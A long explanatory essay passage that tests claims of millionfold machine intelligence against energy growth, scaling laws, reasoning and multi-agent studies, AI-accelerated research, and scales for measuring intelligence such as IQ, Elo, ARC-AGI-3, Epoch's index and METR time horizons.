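Past growth in electricity use also shows how long extrapolations can mislead. American electricity use grew by 7 or 8% a year in the 1950s and 1960s. At that rate it would have increased more than thirtyfold in the next fifty years. It rose about threefold, mostly before 2005, because people wanted only so much electricity at the price. AI might be different if it could do almost any kind of work, since there would be far more uses for additional power. But each new satellite would still need to earn its owners more than it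 cost.

### Factories that build factories

Growth could be much faster than 15% if machines did all the work of making more machines. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described an extreme version in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), a paper about how quickly a civilisation could spread between galaxies. They proposed taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots on Mercury would mine material, make the collectors and launch them, and the collectors would send back energy for more mining.

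Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that half of Mercury's material is suitable. They also assumed that it takes five years to turn material into working collectors. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

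Lifting one kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules. Under these assumptions, a square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun provides about 300 W for lifting, enough to lift 5,300 kilograms in five years. If half of that material is usable and a collector weighs about four kilograms per square metre, one square metre of collector becomes nearly 700 in that time. A swarm that started with one square kilometre would catch a millionth of the Sun's output after four such cycles, about 20 years, and would use up about a millionth of Mercury.

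So energy and raw material would allow very fast growth. But the result depends on the assumption that every cycle takes five years, whether the robots have to make a few hundred square kilometres of collectors or many billions. The robots would also need hundreds of times as many mines, factories and launchers with each cycle, and the calculation doesn't include the time or material to build them. It also omits the computers, although a satellite full of AI chips is a much more complex product than a thin mirror or solar panel.

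In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought start from present-day industry instead and expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and Davidson and Hadshar argue that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double in number about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. With annual doubling, humanity's energy use would reach a millionth of the Sun's output in 24 years, as shown in the bottom row of the table above.

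For that to work, the robots would have to reproduce everything they depend on, including the mines, the power supply and the chip factories. A modern chip factory takes years to build and uses equipment from thousands of suppliers, so chip factories could slow the rest down unless the robots learned to build them much faster. Industry on the Moon would need its own supply chain or regular deliveries from Earth. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate applies once AI can do all the mental work of running and improving industry, and they do not claim that anyone can build a self-reproducing system of this kind today.

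Musk presents the Sun's energy as the source of machine intelligence, but at ordinary growth rates, capturing that energy would take a century or more. Doing it within a few decades would first require AI that could design and run an entire industrial economy without people. Such machines would already exceed human ability in most practical ways, while using far less than a millionth of the Sun's power.

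## Scaling laws and what a million times more computation buys

If somebody does build the satellites and has a million times as much computation as AI companies have now, they could train a larger model or train it for longer, let it think longer before it answers, or run more copies of it. Researchers have measured the gains from each of these, though mostly over much smaller ranges than a factor of a million. Running more copies comes closest to giving proportional returns, but only when the copies work on separate jobs.

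### Training and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A loss of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

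Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law:

**loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05**

C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. Multiplying C by a million divides the loss by 10^(6 × 0.05), or 10^0.3, which is almost exactly 2. The relation held over about eight powers of ten in C, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

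Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Training computation is proportional to N × D, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in equal proportion. A millionfold increase in computation should therefore go into a model with a thousand times as many parameters, trained on a thousand times as much data.

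*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the fit and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected values are 1.82 for E, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. These values predict a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with a millionth of its computation should have a loss of 3.66, so the millionfold increase nearly halves the loss, much as Kaplan's formula predicts. But another millionfold increase would lower it only from 1.97 to 1.83, because nearly all the remaining loss is the floor, E.

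The part of the loss above the floor shrinks about twelvefold with each millionfold increase in computation. But nobody has tested the formula that far beyond the models it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such power laws as local descriptions whose exponents can differ from one range to another.

### Why a small drop in error can matter

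The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy to guess or impossible to predict. If a model learns to work out the murderer's name from the clues in a detective story, its predictions improve on only a few tokens out of a hundred thousand. So a tiny improvement in the average can reflect a major new ability.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing t steps is p^t, so the longest task it can complete with probability s has

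**ln s ÷ ln p**

steps. The table gives this length for an even chance of success, along with the chance of completing a task of 500 steps.

| Errors per step | Steps completed with an even chance | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 95% |

Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task the model can manage and makes it about twelve times as likely to finish 500 steps. Scaling laws predict loss rather than the error rate per step, so they don't give these gains directly. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes does better than the formula predicts.

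Computer chess is a simpler example. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, examined chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computation went with 242 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. If that held over a factor of a million, the gain would be about 1,450 points, six times the gain from a tenfold increase. The stronger program would score more than 99.9% against the weaker one, which would almost never get even a draw. Part of the 242 points may come from better algorithms, which arrived over the same decades as faster computers.

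Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computation also brought steady gains in other fields. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 246-point gain in Go, three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate, and a 6.7-point gain on a 100-point scale for predicting how proteins fold. A score out of 100 can't keep rising at that rate forever, so some of these trends must end even if computation continues to grow.

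Recent language models show a similar relation on Epoch AI's capabilities index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure that implies a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. A millionfold increase would therefore add about 90 points, or about six years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. That is a substantial gain, but it would not make a model a million times smarter.

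### Reinforcement learning

AI companies now follow this training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program reinforces whatever led to correct answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how much additional computation for reinforcement learning improves models. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with eight billion parameters.

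The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

**gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

R₀ is the share before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that brings half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 1, for example, ten times C_mid would bring 91% of the possible gain, and a million times C_mid could add at most the remaining 9%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000.

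The ceiling for their best method was 61%. It depended on the method and the model, unlike a physical limit. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model raised it further. More computation alone therefore has limited value in this kind of training, but researchers can keep raising the ceiling.

### Longer thinking

Every token that a reasoning model writes before it answers takes computation. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens per problem. With 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 28.2% of the problems. Each additional 500 tokens tended to help less, and its accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, 24 times the smallest budget, and was lower at 16,000.

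The gain can be much larger on tasks with many steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to look up a series of words and keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps when it had to answer at once. R1, its thinking version, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the formula above, an even chance of completing 2,100 steps means about one error in 3,000 steps. Models that answered without thinking also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but thinking models did not.

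Newer models still benefit from thinking longer. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, compares the settings that let users choose how long a model thinks. The models that gained most from switching from low to high improved by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 logits, a unit based on the logarithm of the odds of success. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92, enough to raise its chance of solving a problem from 50% to about 71%. That gain is comparable to the gap between two different frontier models.

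Using a millionfold increase in computation this way would take a long time, because each token depends on the ones before and a model has to write them in order. Adding chips gives only a limited speedup. At the same speed, an answer that now takes a minute would take nearly two years.

### More copies

A million copies of a translation program can translate a million documents in the time one copy takes to translate one. For separate jobs like these, output rises in proportion to computation, and this is the best case for claims about aggregate capacity. When the copies have to work on one job, the gain depends on how much of the job they can share. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s, gives the increase in speed from N copies as

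**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If s is 5%, a million copies finish the job only 20 times as fast as one. Even if s is 0.1%, they finish it about 1,000 times as fast. They would reach half of the ideal million-fold speedup only if s were about one in a million.

Copies can also duplicate each other's work. Economists often assume that the output of research rises as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is less than one because some researchers pursue the same ideas. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make discoveries 1,000 times as fast, and if it is 0.75, about 32,000 times as fast. Nobody has measured λ well for AI researchers. Copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do because they tend to produce the same ideas, or less if they can coordinate better.

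Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this duplication in teams of up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The copies answered exam questions on their own, then read each other's answers and revised their own in two more rounds. A team of N copies whose answers have a correlation of ρ contains the equivalent of

**N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

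independent members. On hard multiple-choice questions ρ was about 0.85, so 30 copies counted as about 1.2. On mathematics problems, where the copies wrote out their own answers, they counted as about 1.8. If ρ stays the same as the team grows, the number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so a million copies would add almost nothing. Copies that didn't see each other's answers did better on the mathematics problems, where 30 counted as about six. Mixing different models also helped.

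These were small models answering the same questions, which is a poor use of a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams with single agents on tasks that can be divided, using the same total computation for each. On financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a web-research task, agents that worked without coordinating scored 35% lower than a single agent.

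Coordination takes computation too. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, and performance rose and then fell as agents were added. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns for teams of 2 to 16 identical agents, and better results from varied teams with the same number of calls to the models. None of these experiments came close to a million agents, and better ways of organising them could change the results.

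### Better algorithms

The scaling laws describe what happens when the method stays the same and the computation grows. In practice, methods improve too. Chinchilla used the same amount of training computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters and trained on more than four times as much data. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, over seven points higher than Gopher.

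Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of recent progress in algorithms mostly range from 3 to 10 times a year, so each year developers need a third to a tenth as much computation to reach the same performance. Without any additional energy, better algorithms could have the same effect as a millionfold increase in computation after 12.6 years at 3 times a year, or after six years at 10 times a year.

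One of the studies they cite found slower progress, 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models. This suggests some improvements work only at large scale, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from having more computation. In chess, however, Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov, years before Deep Blue did.

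An algorithm that makes training a million times more efficient reaches the same point on the loss curve as a million times more computation would. Algorithms can also change the curve itself. Khatri and colleagues, for example, raised the performance ceiling for reinforcement learning.

### Machine researchers

If AI can improve algorithms, better AI may produce still better algorithms, and progress could accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

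METR's estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence. Even so, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's estimate as the main evidence for the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI researchers in 2027.

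Whether this acceleration could sustain itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues published a calculation that gaining one point on Epoch AI's index takes about 15% more computation, or algorithms that are 15% more efficient. On their assumptions, each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to continue without more people or chips. They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% and rising.

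The acceleration could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half, as in Amdahl's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research tasks. Making an existing AI run on less computation allows more copies, but the work still has to wait for people to do whatever the AI can't. Making the AI more capable shortens that wait by reducing the number of tasks that only people can do.

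Even AI that could do every research task would need computers to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. This supports the case for more computation, which could allow far more experiments as well as larger models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the combination:

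**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45**

A million times as much labour with the same computation would make progress about 2,000 times as fast. If both rose a millionfold, progress would be a million times as fast, at least until the easier ideas ran out. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to increase its research computation as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but training computation is separate from the computation Anthropic uses for experiments.

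The formula assumes that more labour can always make up for some missing computation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this assumption with two models and gets opposite results. In the first, labour easily substitutes for computation. In the second, which accounts for the growing amount of computation needed for experiments on frontier-sized models, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more computation. The data are too limited to show which model is right.

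### Data, laboratories and hard problems

A millionfold increase over Chinchilla's computation would require 1.4 quadrillion training tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that usable public text written by people came to about 300 trillion tokens, or about a fifth of that. Developers can reuse text, generate more with models, or train on problems that a program can check. These methods work best in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can tell whether an answer is right. Good training data about managing a company or judging a novel is harder to produce.

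Some knowledge also has to come from the physical world. If researchers need five years to find out whether a drug prevents a disease, a faster computer doesn't shorten the wait unless it can predict the result well enough to make the trial unnecessary. It may still help them choose better drugs and run more trials at once. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* considers it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, but questions whether a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main constraint on other technologies. If laboratories, materials and time matter more, a million times as many machine scientists would produce far less than a million times as much new technology.

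Other problems grow exponentially harder with size. If a chess player had ten possible moves at every turn, looking one turn further ahead would multiply the number of positions to check by ten. A computer that checked every position would therefore see only six turns further with a million times the power. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so a million times the power allows only about 20 more choices.

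Good algorithms often avoid checking every possibility, as modern chess programs do, but for some problems nobody knows a shortcut that helps enough. One such problem is finding the key to well-designed encryption with a 256-bit key, which has about 10^77 possible values. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, running at the Landauer limit, could erase 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. Even if testing a key took just one erasure, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^22 years, or two trillion times the age of the universe.

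### How much room software has

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further AI could advance through better software, better chips and more chips. It measures all three in effective computation, the amount of computation that would bring the same improvement with today's methods and chips. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note.

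| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective computation |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12 times |
| Chips, with present technology | About 10^2 times |
| Chips, near the Landauer limit | About 10^6 times |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | About 10^5 times |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 10^14 times |

For its software estimate, Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and that training a future model it calls GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of the model's operations were as useful as a brain's, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need 10^5 times fewer operations to train. Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 powers of ten, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best possible way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 powers of ten, with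 a midpoint of 12.

The figure of 10^24 FLOP is the computation a brain would perform in about 30 years at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. His low estimate would make the potential gain from software 100 times larger, and his high estimate would make it 100 times smaller. The estimated gain of 4 to 10 powers of ten from improving on the brain is much more speculative, since nobody has built a system that learns as efficiently as a person, let alone a million times more efficiently.

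Using all the energy of the Sun instead of all the energy available on Earth would increase effective computation by a factor of about 10^9. If Forethought is right, better software could increase it by more. If software kept improving threefold each year, it would take about 25 years to improve by a factor of 10^12. The rate would probably fall as the remaining improvements became harder to find, unless machine researchers found them faster.

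## Tests that put humans and machines on one scale

The claim that a machine could have a million times the intelligence of humanity is meaningful only on a scale that scores both people and machines, allows one score to be a multiple of another, and includes a rule for combining the scores of eight billion people. Researchers have built several scales that meet some of these requirements.

### Ranks, intervals and multiples

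In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the arithmetic they allow. Three of his types bear on claims about intelligence.

| Scale | What it shows | Example | Meaning of "twice as much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Finishing places in a race | None |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Temperature in °C | None, though one difference can be twice another |
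| Ratio | Order, differences and multiples | Length | The same in every unit |

A real multiple stays the same when the units change. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. But a day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as one at 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36.

An IQ score starts as the number of questions a person answers correctly. The test's publisher ranks that number against the results of a sample of people of the same age, then converts the rank to a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 98% of the sample gets about 130. Many psychologists treat IQ points as equal intervals, but the intervals are equal only because publishers impose the bell curve.

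An IQ score expresses a rank among people, so the scale can't measure anything above the highest-ranked person. The best of 8.09 billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A machine that beat this person would rank above everyone, but its score couldn't show whether it was slightly or vastly better. Adding IQ scores together is also meaningless. Ten people with an IQ of 100 don't make one person with an IQ of 1,000, and if publishers had set the average at zero instead of 100, humanity's total would be zero.

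An IQ test can rank a machine among people on the test's own questions, but the score is a weaker guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's score on a few puzzles helps to predict how they will do at school or work. A language model's training data may have included similar puzzles, and the model may fail at things that anyone with the same score would find easy.

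Chess ratings come closer to supporting a claim that one player is many times better than another. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, but a lead of 400 rating points means that the stronger player should score ten game points for every one the opponent scores. "A million times better" could therefore mean a lead of 2,400 rating points. At the rate Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs, a million times more computation adds only about 1,450 rating points, which gives odds of 4,200 to one. A lead of 2,400 would take about eight billion times more computation. Elo ratings can compare people and programs because both can play the same game against each other, but no single game represents intelligence in general.

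### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't refer to people at all in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. The intelligence of an agent π is

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

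The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest ones count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

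The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise reward across all these environments and that no real computer could run. The limit of 1 can rule out a machine scoring a million times as much as a person. If a person can earn the full reward in just one environment whose program is 19 bits long, that environment adds 2^-19, or nearly two millionths, to the person's score. Even AIXI could then score at most about half a million times as much.

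The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number may be large. A difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, however foolishly it behaves, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

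Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype that tests agents on a random sample of short programs. The prototype ranked a few learning programs in a plausible order, with an agent that acted at random at the bottom and a simplified version of AIXI at the top. They did not test people.

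*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This is a good objection, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations and doesn't imply that success in a simple world shows more intelligence than success in a complicated one.

### Learning from little experience

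The AI researcher François Chollet argued in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) that skill by itself proves little, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his definition is

**intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]**

Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the system already knows or has practised. The full formula also includes the skill level the system reaches. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

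Chollet's ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one set-up and 62.7% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the foundation released on 4 December for newer models.

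| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up with the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No figure |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 points in the standard set-up but by less than three with the adapter, so the gap between the two models also depends on the software around them.

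GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. By that count, it learns these games more efficiently than most people. But Chollet's formula divides by everything the player already knows or has practised, which a count of actions leaves out. A person of twenty has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, whereas Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Measured by words alone, language models learn thousands of times less efficiently than people. That comparison is also unfair, because it leaves out the person's twenty years of seeing and handling things and the instincts that evolution took a very long time to produce, and nobody has a common unit for all of these.

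Models are also outgrowing the tests, which can't measure improvement beyond a score of 100%. The winning score in the contest on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The foundation plans an early 2027 launch for ARC-AGI-4, which will require players to invent ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Eighteen scores or one

José Hernández-Orallo, who has studied the measurement of machine intelligence for decades, prefers a profile of abilities to a single score. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), he and his colleagues set out 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands on dimensions such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial navigation, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them and explains that the language model GPT-4o applies the rubrics, rating each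 question from 0 to 5 on each dimension. A system's ability on a dimension is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

These levels describe the questions, so, unlike IQ scores, they don't depend on who else took the test. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the project, reported that the method also predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new questions.

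Someone claiming that a machine has a million times a person's intelligence would still have to combine 18 numbers into one. It is hard to show that level 4 in logical reasoning is worth as much as level 4 in understanding other minds, or that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The ratings are also a language model's judgements, so they include its mistakes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the opposite approach and combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

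**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. A program then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. This lets researchers compare two models that nobody has run on the same benchmark, provided that other models link the two sets of tests.

The result is an interval scale. Epoch AI says that a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that a score means nothing on its own. Epoch AI chose 130 as the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. According to "The Epoch Brief" (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, which is 1.34 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. If Epoch AI had set the two reference models at 30 and 50, the record would be 74, or 2.5 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but the lead would still be 44 points.

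A single number also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164, but on software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The index may not predict job performance, since its two leading models were among the six that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

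Placing people on the index would be harder still, because the formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty, D, for everyone. In March 2026 ARC-AGI-3 was easy for people and nearly impossible for every model, so no single value of D can describe it.

### A million times the task length

METR's time horizon, by contrast, does allow multiples. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve that predicts each model's success from the logarithm of the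 human time. The curve has the form

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

Wijk and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

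Time has a true zero, so a 27-hour task is 27 times as long as a one-hour task. But that ratio compares the lengths of the tasks, not the intelligence of whoever does them. A programmer who can finish a week-long project isn't forty times as intelligent as one who can manage only an hour's work. The second may lack experience, patience, or a good way of taking notes.

Task difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

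The time horizon and Epoch AI's index can give very different multiples for the same improvement. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. A millionfold increase in the time horizon takes about twenty doublings, so it would correspond to a gain of about 100 points. That could take a model from 130 to 230 on the index while its time horizon went from one hour to 114 years. At the current pace, twenty doublings would take about six years. But starting from 27 hours, they would lead to tasks that take a person about 13,000 working years, which is too long for METR to time anyone doing them.

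The human times are uncertain even for short tasks. METR averages only the successful attempts and uses estimates for tasks that no one completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that these choices change the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less reliable, because including people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

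Time horizons also vary by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the leading models of the time could handle an hour or more of programming or reasoning but only about two minutes of using a computer through its screen. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic. METR's latest update adds more open-ended work, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

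### Adding minds together

Musk often compares AI with the sum of human intelligence, which could be calculated in several ways. One could count brains, as with a figure in brain equivalents, add up hours of mental work, or list every problem that at least one person can solve. If everyone on Earth were a copy of the same competent accountant, the first two totals would stay about the same, but the list of solvable problems would be much shorter.

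The psychologist Ivan Steiner showed in 1972 that the right way to combine people's contributions depends on the task. Fruit pickers' output adds up. A group solving a riddle needs only one person who sees the answer, so it depends on its best member. Climbers sharing a rope move at the pace of the slowest. Adding a million people would multiply the harvest. It would also improve the odds of solving the riddle, though each extra person would help less than the one before, and it would almost certainly slow the climb.

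Groups can outdo their best member, but adding people doesn't always help. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students a code-breaking problem to solve alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three did better than the best of three people working separately. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

Anita Woolley and colleagues asked in 2010 whether groups have something like an IQ. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

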